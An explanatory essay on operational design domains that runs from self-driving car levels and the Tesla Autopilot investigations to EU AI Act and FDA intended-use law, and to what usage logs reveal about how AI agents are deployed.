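# Operational design domains for AI agents: intended design and observed use

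## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions that engineers design an automated system to work in. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include roads, speeds and weather. Aviation and rail engineers have since adopted it, and researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. For both cars and software, the conditions a developer designed for may differ from those in which people use the system, and either may differ from the conditions in which anyone has shown that it works.

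### The definition, applied to one car feature

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include the environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, among others.

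J3016 gives the example of a feature that drives the car only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with the road in good repair and clear lane markings. Suppose the carmaker also restricts it to daylight. In a freeway jam on a clear afternoon, the car is inside its domain. It leaves the domain if heavy rain sets in, the sun goes down, the traffic speeds up, or the car exits onto an ordinary street. According to SAE International, a feature has a single ODD, however many variables go into it, and works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria at once.

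Some limits follow from what the vehicle can sense or do. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for engineers, notes that cameras work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight and that stopping distances change on water or ice. SAE International notes in a footnote that a manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, such as revenue potential or its strategy for managing risk. So when a condition is outside the ODD, the manufacturer did not design for it or does not vouch for the car in it, but the car would not necessarily fail.

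### Why the domain separates Level 4 from Level 5

SAE International sorts driving features into six levels. The levels depend mostly on how the person and the machine divide the work, including the "fallback", the response when the system fails or the car leaves its domain. The last column of SAE's table covers the domain.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | ODD |
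|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A user ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The rows for Level 4 and Level 5 differ in one cell. Systems at both levels do all of the driving and deal with their own failures, but a Level 4 system does so only within stated conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers through city traffic with nobody in the driver's seat, are a familiar Level 4 example. Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* argues that the empty seat does not show that a system is Level 5. Even if Waymo adds cities or learns to cope with extreme winter weather,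 its system will stay at Level 4 as long as it has defined boundaries.

A lower-level driving system can handle harder driving than a higher-level one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out nearly everything that makes driving hard. A Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is a much greater technical achievement, although it still needs a person to take over. SAE International defines the "unlimited" domain of Level 5 by what a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage within the car's region of the world, so a Level 5 car would still pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm or at a flooded road.

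The levels also reflect what the manufacturer intended, not measured performance. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing. A feature designed for Level 5 remains Level 5 even if it encounters a road it cannot handle. A person who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as the user who is ready to take over. This is sensible for a vocabulary, since a classification that changed with every lapse would be useless. But a buyer can learn from the level only what the manufacturer designed the car to do, not how the car performs or how people behave in it.

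### What should happen at the boundary

SAE International expects Level 3 and Level 4 features to monitor their own limits and operate only within them. When a Level 3 feature reaches a limit, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time to respond. A Level 4 feature has to work even if no one responds. If the freeway it is designed for ends while the passenger is asleep, it has to bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the circumstances, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder with its hazard lights on, or drive back to the depot.

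A brief departure from the listed conditions does not always count as leaving the domain. J3016 gives the example of a highway feature that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade for a short stretch, the system can use its map or follow the car ahead, but if they stay obscured for longer, it prompts the person to take over. Somebody therefore has to decide how long the system can continue without visible lines, which the list of conditions alone does not specify.

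From 1 July 2027, China will impose requirements on how Level 3 and Level 4 cars trigger and carry out their minimum-risk strategies, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. Operators can also narrow the domain themselves. After its cars ran into flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio in May 2026, Waymo suspended or restricted some of its operations while it worked on improvements, according to Engadget.

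### Aircraft, trains and farm machines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) split the idea in two in its machine-learning guidance of March 2024. The "operational domain" describes the conditions for the whole system. The ODD belongs to the machine-learning component inside it and refines those conditions to the detail engineers need to select training data and, later, to monitor the data the component receives in service. Road engineers tend to build a domain from scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from data. EASA has left developers to work out much of the detail. To help fill this gap, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular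 language for defining both kinds of domain.

For rail, a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, ties the ODD to "a given AI system" and no longer to a vehicle. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, argue in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that every application of AI would benefit from having an ODD. Their example is a model that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts set the acceptable brightness of the image, allowed the camera's view to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way, and let the piece sit up to 5 millimetres out of position. These conditions all describe the input that the model receives, rather than a place or the weather. Engineers also use the term for ships and agricultural robots. The conditions for a driverless tractor would presumably include slope and soil, instead of the lanes and traffic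 that matter for a car.

### From vehicles to AI agents

Following the international standard ISO 22989, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues define an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. An *AI agent* is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*. The welding model only produces a verdict, whereas an agent might act on that verdict by ordering a replacement part.

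An agent's operating conditions therefore include the tasks people give it, the documents it reads, the tools it can call and the permissions it holds. These are harder to list than roads and weather, especially for a *general-purpose agent*, one built for a wide, open-ended range of tasks.

A narrow agent is easier to reason about. A hypothetical company uses an agent to read supplier invoices, check them against orders and schedule payments. The developer states that the agent is for English-language invoices under 5,000 euros. If an invoice in German arrives, the closest equivalent to a car pulling onto the hard shoulder would be for the agent to schedule no payment and pass the invoice to a clerk.

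### Three meanings of "the domain"

People may mean any of three things by this agent's domain. The *declared domain* is the conditions and uses that the developer, or the company deploying the agent, states it is meant for. The law has a related notion, the "intended purpose" for which a provider supplies a system. *Observed use* is the conditions, tasks and permissions under which the company actually uses the agent, according to its records. The *demonstrated domain* is the conditions for which there is evidence that the agent performs acceptably.

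Safety engineers want the declared domain to match the evidence. EASA (2026), in a summary of its approach for other aviation authorities, asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Hawkins asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for the defined conditions falls short, he would have the developer restrict them further. Narrowing the declared domain in this way does not by itself keep users within it.

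Declaration, use and evidence can come apart in six ways, and the invoice agent supplies an invented case of each.

| Declared? | Used? | Demonstrated? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Staff photograph crumpled English invoices with their phones. The developer tested only clean digital files. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent did well in tests on invoices from Irish suppliers. The company has no Irish suppliers. |
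| Yes | No | No | An English invoice for 3,000 euros could run to 400 lines. Nobody has tested one that long, and nobody has sent one. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Staff submit English invoices for 6,000 euros. Tests went well up to 10,000 euros, but the developer chose a lower limit to reduce its liability. |
| No | Yes | No | Staff submit German invoices, on which nobody has tested the agent. |
| No | No | Yes | The agent passed tests on credit notes. The developer left them out of the declaration, and clerks process them by hand. |

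Nothing goes wrong yet in conditions where nobody uses the agent, but the 400-line invoice will cause a problem when it arrives. The 6,000-euro invoice breaks the developer's terms, which may matter a good deal in a dispute, but the evidence suggests that the agent can handle it. The German invoices are the obvious danger, but a simple language check would catch them.

The crumpled photographs are worse in one respect, because they would pass every check against the declaration. They are in English, come from suppliers and are under 5,000 euros, and the developer never thought to mention image quality. Hawkins warns that a condition missing from the ODD may be left out of the safety work altogether and lead to hazards that nobody anticipated. More detail could help prevent such omissions, but he also points out that very detailed descriptions can become intractable. He suggests starting with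 a coarse description and refining it where a condition turns out to affect the vehicle.

### How a little outside use changes the failure rate

Suppose the company gives the agent 10,000 tasks (these figures, again, are invented). Of these, 9,400 fall inside the declared domain, and the agent fails on 47 of them, or 0.5%. The other 600 fall outside it, some in the wrong language and some over the limit, and the agent fails on 48 of them, or 8%. So 6% of the tasks account for about half of the failures. The company sees 95 failures, a rate of 0.95%, while a developer who counted only tasks inside the declared domain would report 0.5%. The developer's figure would be correct for those tasks, but the company cares about the failure rate across all the tasks it gives the agent.

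The overall rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by use. If *p* is the share of tasks from outside the domain, then

overall failure rate = (1 − *p*) × 0.5% + *p* × 8%.

With *p* at 6%, the total is 0.95%. If staff grow bolder and *p* doubles to 12%, the total rises to 1.4%, although the agent is as good as before. Someone who sees only the total might conclude that the agent had got worse and ask the developer to repair it.

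The split also affects which remedy is worth paying for. Halving the failure rate inside the domain would avoid about 23 failures, but could take a lot of engineering. Sending all 600 invoices outside the domain to a clerk would avoid 48 failures, minus any mistakes the clerk made, but the company would have to pay for the clerk's time. These counts may understate the difference, since a wrong payment on an invoice above 5,000 euros is likely to cost more than one on a smaller invoice.

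Staff may still resist the change, because the agent handles 552 of the 600 outside invoices correctly. A clerk who has seen it get eleven out of every twelve German invoices right has no obvious reason to stop sending them.

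## The domain a developer declares, and who answers for use outside it

The developer of the invoice agent declares that it is for English-language supplier invoices under 5,000 euros. A buyer could read this as a *description* of what the developer designed the agent to handle, a *promise* that the agent will handle such invoices to some standard, or a *restriction* that forbids customers from giving it anything else.

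The difference matters once something goes wrong. Suppose a clerk submits a German invoice for 1,200 euros with a note at the bottom that the company has already paid. The agent misses the note and pays again. The supplier has since gone bankrupt, so somebody has to bear the loss. Now suppose the agent makes the same mistake with a clerk's photo of a crumpled English invoice.

| The declaration is a... | German invoice, paid twice | Crumpled English invoice, paid twice |
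|---|---|---|
| Description | The declaration was accurate. Who bears the loss depends on other facts. | The declaration left out image quality. The developer may have to answer for the omission. |
| Promise | The developer promised nothing about German. The company bears the loss. | The developer broke its promise and bears the loss. |
| Restriction | The company broke the rule and bears the loss. | The company kept to the rule. Whether the developer bears the loss depends on other facts. |

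The company loses its 1,200 euros on the German invoice whether the developer's declaration is a promise or a restriction, but it has done something wrong only if the declaration is a restriction. In that case, the developer could object even if the agent had read the invoice correctly. If the declaration is only a promise, the company took a chance and was unlucky.

Under SAE International's definition, an ODD describes what engineers designed a system to handle. Salespeople tend to treat that description as a promise, and lawyers as a restriction. A developer can enforce a restriction in software, for example by making the agent reject German invoices, or state it in the manual and rely on customers to read it.

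### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definitions used in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The developer of a system is its *provider*, and a company that uses the system is a *deployer*. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, the technical documentation, and any promotional or sales material. The provider therefore can't define the purpose in the manual alone. If the instructions for the invoice agent limit it to English but the sales brochure shows it reading a bill in German, the brochure is also evidence of the intended purpose.

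The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. A provider could therefore report better performance by narrowing that purpose, without changing the system. The same effect appears in the invented invoice example, where the developer's failure rate is 0.5% and the company's is 0.95%.

A second definition partly makes up for this. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave and what other software, AI or not, might do with the system. A clerk who submits a German invoice because the last eleven went through is misusing the agent in this sense, even without a bad motive. So is a purchasing agent that forwards German invoices automatically. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

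Most of the heavier duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and systems inside certain regulated products. An agent that pays invoices is probably not high-risk. But the company using it might notice that it is good at pulling facts out of documents and have it rank job applications. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as a provider and takes on a provider's obligations. The original developer stops being the provider of that specific system.

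The developer must still give the new provider technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant it targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. In this respect the Act treats a declared domain as a restriction, which takes little effort to write. Using an agent to pay German invoices instead of English ones would not trigger any of these provisions, since the change makes the agent no more high-risk.

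These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its most notable effect, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), is to give organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. These rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The postponement covers Article 25, but the definitions in Article 3 have applied since February 2025. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators point to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to comply. They also took AI inside machinery out of the high-risk regime, although Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2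 August 2026* (2026) notes that toys, lifts and medical devices remain in it.

### Intended use and off-label use of medical devices

American medical device law gives less weight to the maker's own words. A maker's duties depend on the device's *intended use*, which the regulation 21 CFR 801.4 defines as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the label. According to eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), their statements can show that intent, but so can the device's design or composition and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

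When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised the regulation in 2021, one commenter wanted the agency to consider only promotional claims. The FDA refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2021) that manufacturers could then escape regulation by omitting claims or making false ones. One of its examples was a shop in Duluth, Minnesota, that sold synthetic marijuana labelled as incense and "not for human consumption". The sellers knew that their customers consumed it, and a jury convicted them. In a 1992 case, a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves argued that it did not intend them for medical procedures. Its only customer bought gloves solely for such procedures, and the court held that the gloves were medical devices.

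By this standard, the invoice developer's "English only" declaration would count for little if the developer had trained the agent on thousands of German invoices and sold it mainly in Munich.

The FDA has had more trouble with makers who only know about other uses. Until 2021 the regulation contained a "knowledge provision", which required a manufacturer that knew buyers would use a device for another purpose to provide labelling for that purpose. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* describes the provision as a long-standing problem. According to LexBlog, if the FDA had kept it, a manufacturer would have had to update its label for every outside use it became aware of and stop selling the product until the FDA approved the new use.

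Under the current text, a firm is not considered to intend a new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use an approved device that way, though that knowledge still counts alongside other evidence. A company that knows surgeons put its stent in a different vessel, and then makes the stent in a size that fits only that vessel, would struggle to deny that it intended that use. The FDA also says it would not hold specific safety warnings against a firm that sent them to doctors to reduce the risk to patients from an unapproved use. Without that assurance, a firm that knew of a danger outside its device's domain would have had a reason not to warn doctors.

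This leaves room for *off-label use*, in which a doctor uses an approved product for something the label does not cover. The FDA accepts that health care providers make professional judgements about such uses. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* defends the practice as necessary because the agency could never oversee labels for every clinical use and patient group. On this view, the regulator and the medical profession share responsibility for whether a device is safe and effective.

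The argument depends on the doctor. The FDA's definition of health care providers covers people whom a state has licensed or otherwise authorised to prescribe or use medical products. They have training, a patient in front of them and a licence they could lose, while the clerk with the German invoice has none of these. A company could create a similar role, perhaps by allowing only a senior accountant to approve invoices outside the declared domain, but the agent's declaration would not require it to.

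A software maker can lock a function instead of only warning against its use. The FDA notes that it may not always examine a locked function when it reviews a device. If the firm later wants to unlock the function, it must first obtain whatever clearance the function needs. The FDA gives a lock more weight than the jury in Minnesota gave the words "not for human consumption" on a packet, presumably because customers cannot ignore a lock. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a payment tool that blocks every invoice above 5,000 euros.

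### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of customers using a system outside the conditions its maker declared for it. It combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 feature, so the driver has to watch the road at all times.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot struck a semitrailer that was turning left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the car was going 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

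Tesla's statements conflict on whether the car was inside its declared domain. The owner's manual described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads", which would include US Highway 27A. One page later, the manual specified roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps", which excluded Highway 27A because other traffic can turn across it at ordinary junctions. The car's software classed the road as a "preferred roadway" and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph.

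The NTSB distinguishes between *soft constraints*, which are cautions in the manual and on the screen, and *hard constraints*, which the car imposes. Tesla had used only a soft constraint to limit Autosteer to certain roads. A hard constraint required drivers to touch the steering wheel from time to time, but above 45 mph the first warning came only after one to five minutes, whatever the type of road. According to Consumer Reports, the driver held the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes of Autopilot driving before the crash.

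The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system against Tesla's guidance. According to EHS Today, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they are designed for. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* says the NTSB found that a risk of misuse remains as long as the systems do not restrict themselves. Tesla told Fortune (2017) that Autopilot "significantly increases safety" and that the company would evaluate the recommendations and continue to tell customers that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving.

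The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that handles recalls, began its own investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. By June 2022 it had reviewed 191 crashes in detail and set aside 85 because outside factors, such as another driver's actions, played a role or the evidence was unclear. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in about a quarter of the other 106, the main factor appeared to be that the driver used the system where the manual warned of limitations, such as on an ordinary road, in rain or on ice. In about half of the 106, the driver did not respond adequately.

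Crashes with emergency vehicles prompted the investigation. All sixteen that NHTSA analysed took place on controlled-access highways, the type of road in Autopilot's domain, so restricting it to those highways would not have prevented any of them.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly for reasons similar to those before, and sorted the remaining 467 into three categories. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) lists the categories, and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the number of fatal crashes in each.

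| What happened | Crashes | Share of the 467 | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | 45% | 13 |
| The car left the road in low grip, for example in the wet | 145 | 31% | 0 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | 24% | 0 |

Only the low-grip crashes were by definition outside Tesla's recommendations, and none of them was fatal. The categories are based on how a car crashed, not whether it was on a road Tesla had named, so we can't tell from the figures what share of the deaths happened outside the declared domain. Some did, including one that NHTSA describes in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in much the same way as in the Williston crash seven years earlier.

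The counts do not give a crash rate either. Tesla does not learn of every crash involving Autopilot, even severe ones, and NHTSA says this leaves the true rate uncertain. The evidence for a defect comes from individual crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with good enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had also met Tesla's criteria for paying attention. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that could operate very freely. The agency also said the name "Autopilot" may lead people to trust the system too much.

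In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, across all its models with any version of Autopilot. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that it did so to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but maintained that the driver operates the vehicle and is responsible for it. Its software update made alerts more prominent, suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and added checks when a driver used Autosteer off controlled-access highways. Drivers could still use the feature outside the roads Tesla had declared, under closer supervision, although the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that it be locked to those roads.

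On the day NHTSA closed its old inquiry, it opened a new one into whether the recall remedy was enough. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that Tesla had updated 2,002,587 of the vehicles, or 98.6%, by July 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether the software works.

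### Must a developer prevent misuse that it can foresee?

NHTSA wrote in 2022 that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse was foreseeable given how the system works. Behind this is a general argument, which applies to software agents as much as to cars:

1. The developer can foresee that people will use the system outside its declared domain, and that this will do harm.
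2. The developer can prevent that use.
3. Anyone who can foresee and prevent a harmful use has a duty to prevent it.

If all three are true, a developer has to do more than declare a domain. It has to enforce it.

Foresight is easy to establish in Tesla's case, at least after 2016, but it is harder to say what foresight should mean in general. If a duty begins only when a developer actually knows of an outside use, as under the FDA's old provision, a developer can avoid the duty by not looking. The AI Act's test, what one could *reasonably* foresee, prevents this, but it is vague because almost any misuse looks foreseeable once it has happened. The invoice developer could surely predict that a European company would receive some German invoices, but might not have predicted the coat pocket.

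Whether a developer can prevent use outside the domain depends on the condition. Tesla's software already looked up each road's class on a map to set the maximum speed, so it could have refused to engage Autosteer on roads with cross traffic without a new sensor, just by adding a rule. A restriction on wet roads is harder to enforce because the car has to work out how much grip it has. For the invoice agent, checks on language and amount are simple, and a check on image quality is possible but will reject some legible photographs. People also find ways around checks. A clerk who knows that the agent rejects German could run the invoice through a translation program and submit the result, which is in English and under 5,000 euros.

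The claim that foresight and ability create a duty is the most disputed part. One objection is that the user is responsible, because Tesla told its drivers what Autosteer was for, the law treats a driver as an adult in charge of a vehicle, and a person who ignores a warning should not be able to pass the consequences to the company that gave it. This objection has some merit, and the NTSB did name the driver's inattention as a cause. But it also named the design, and the driver's responsibility does not rule out the company's.

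A product can also influence how people use it, which weakens the objection. NHTSA found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and switched Autosteer off when they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. People who never agreed to the conditions in the owner's manual also bear some of the risk. NHTSA describes a crash in North Carolina in which a Tesla seriously injured a child getting off a school bus. The argument for user responsibility is more persuasive when the user knows more than the developer about the case at hand, as a surgeon does, and when the harm falls mainly on the user.

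The other objection is that restrictions can do harm. Defenders of off-label medicine make this point about patients, and Tesla could make it about road deaths. If Autopilot makes driving safer, blocking it on ordinary roads could lead to more deaths. But it would have to make driving safer on those roads in particular, and the gaps that NHTSA found in the crash data make this hard to check.

Suppose a clerk could process the invoice agent's out-of-domain invoices for 5 euros each without making mistakes. In the invented figures, sending all 600 to the clerk would cost 3,000 euros and prevent 48 failures, or 62.50 euros per failure prevented. The developer should block the German invoices immediately if a typical mistake is a second payment of 1,200 euros to a bankrupt supplier, but should let the agent keep processing them if the average mistake costs the company 20 euros to correct.

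So the argument supports only a duty to take measures in proportion to the likely harm, which is weaker than its conclusion. Blocking is the strongest such measure, but a developer might instead show a warning, ask for a second person's approval or lower the payment limit. Tesla's extra checks off the highway are also a measure short of blocking, and the 20 later crashes are relevant to whether they were strong enough.

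### General-purpose agents

The invoice agent has one job, so it is fairly clear when a company gives it another, but a general-purpose agent has no single job. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one that can serve a variety of purposes, which fits poorly with rules that depend on a single intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify.

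A provider could declare a broad purpose, such as help with office work. Almost nothing a customer did would then fall outside the domain, and a tester measuring the agent's "ability to achieve its intended purpose" would not know which tasks to test. Ranking job applications is also office work, so the provider might have unintentionally declared a high-risk use.

A developer can instead declare a broad purpose with exceptions. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use Copilot, its general assistant, to filter job applications. If someone at a company used Copilot to screen CVs anyway, the company would be treated as having changed the system's intended purpose. A lawyer at the firm William Fry calls the EU provisions a potential "massive time bomb", because companies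 could become providers of high-risk systems without realising it.

The wording of the Act leaves some doubt about this. It defines intended purpose as what the *provider* intends, and an employee who pastes CVs into Copilot does not change what Microsoft intends. For Article 25 to have any effect, a deployer must be able to give the system a new purpose. A personnel department can more plausibly do that as a matter of policy than one employee can on the company's behalf but against its instructions.

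If the company does become the provider, it needs to know how the assistant tends to fail on CVs, but a clear ban on high-risk uses releases the original developer from the duty to share that information. This is fair to a developer that meant the ban, but it would also help one that advertised its agent for every office task and added the ban on its lawyers' advice. Since the Act counts sales material as evidence of purpose, a regulator could perhaps argue that such a ban was not clear.

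The argument from foreseeable misuse is weaker here than it was for Autopilot. The developer of a general-purpose agent can foresee that some customers will use it for hiring, but not which ones, and a CV looks much like other documents people ask an agent to summarise. To block this use reliably, the developer would have to inspect its customers' work, including documents they have good reason to keep private. The company doing the hiring is better placed to prevent this use, if its managers know how their staff use the agent.

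## What records of use show about AI agents

Managers who want to know how their staff use an agent can start with its logs. In the hypothetical invoice company, a log entry might contain the invoice, the agent's tool calls, and the name of any clerk who approved the payment. From enough entries, a manager could work out the *tasks delegated* (the jobs people give the agent, such as paying an invoice or ranking a CV), the *conditions met* (such as German text or a blurred photograph), and the *authority granted* (what the agent may do without asking, such as whether it can send 4,000 euros or only prepare the transfer).

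The companies that develop AI models hold logs like these for large numbers of customers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's agent Codex. Researchers without access to such logs need other evidence. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted the tools that developers publish for agents and how often people download them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) questioned the people who build agents.

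| Study | What the researchers counted | Tasks | Conditions | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tool calls through the API; sessions in Claude Code | By industry | Hardly at all | Approvals, interruptions and safeguards |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex users, requests and output | In detail | The user's job and type of account | Indirectly, through running time and the number of agents a user runs at once |
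| Stein | Published tools and their downloads | Roughly, from the tools' descriptions | Whether a tool works in a closed or an open environment | What a tool lets an agent do, but not what users permit |
| Pan and colleagues | Answers from people who build agents | By industry | Who uses the agent and how fast it must respond | Steps before a person steps in; limits on access |

These studies cover conditions least, yet conditions make up almost all of an ODD for a car. For example, the invoice developer could not have learned about the crumpled photographs from any of these studies.

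### Counting tasks by tool call

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API and found that nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

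Anthropic had Claude classify the calls that Claude had made, based on the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Claude could answer "not inferable". It also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the scores, so it uses them only to compare actions. It checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but its researchers couldn't read the customers' calls because of privacy rules. A model that mistook a simulated bank for a real one while it worked might well make the same mistake when it classified the call.

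The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Suppose customers give agents 900 invoices that take five calls each and 100 coding tasks that take 60 calls each. The invoices produce 4,500 calls and the coding tasks 6,000, so coding is 10% of the tasks but 57% of the calls. If coding accounts for half of all calls, and a coding task takes *k* times as many calls as the average other task, coding's share of tasks is 1/(1 + *k*), or 20% when *k* is 4. Anthropic cannot reliably link API calls into sessions, so it cannot correct for this.

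The share of activity that belongs to computing and mathematical occupations depends on how activity is counted. Some of the figures Stein compiled for this share are based on counts of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

| What the figure counts | Computing and mathematical share |
|---|---|
| Queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | 30% |
| Use of Anthropic's API | 52% |
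| Tokens through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models | 58% |
| Published agent tools | 66% |
| Downloads of agent tools | 92% |

A survey of builders gives different results again, because it counts each system once, however many calls it makes. Pan and colleagues received answers about the field of use for 69 agents in production or pilot trials, and builders could name more than one field. Technology was the most common at 48%, but finance and banking had 44% and corporate services 42%. The researchers recruited largely through events at Berkeley and their own professional networks, and they do not present these numbers as estimates for agents in general. Still, the survey shows that agents are used outside software, though they may make fewer calls there.

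### How Codex outgrew software development

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. Johnston and colleagues, who are OpenAI employees and contractors, write that it was "originally designed for software development". Its weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026, and the number of non-developers grew faster than the number of developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives the growth among non-developers in each of the three populations that Johnston and colleagues compare.

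| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the tokens that the two products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Growth in non-developer users of Codex since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |

Johnston and colleagues identified developers with an automated classifier that labels each request by the sort of person likely to make it. Each user gets the label that appears most often in their requests over 30 days. In a comparison with job titles for a small sample of employees, the classifier had put over 90% of engineers among the developers and over 90% of sales staff among the "general knowledge workers". But the label depends on what users request, so a lawyer who spent the month writing scripts would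 count as a developer.

Developers remain the majority, at about 67% of organisational users and 59% of individual ones when their labels are added together. The next largest groups are product and project managers in organisations and students and academics on individual accounts, each with 7%. Very small groups can grow by large multiples. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly users in corporate legal work grew 108-fold from February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering, but legal and policy users make up only 0.6% of organisational accounts in the study.

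A separate classifier sorted requests into tasks by the outcome the user wanted. Software work is the most common kind in all three populations. The largest categories are engineering operations, writing code, understanding code, managing applications and checking code. Organisational customers concentrate more on coding, while OpenAI's staff do more research and business work. These shares weight every user equally, so one person who sends thousands of requests cannot dominate them.

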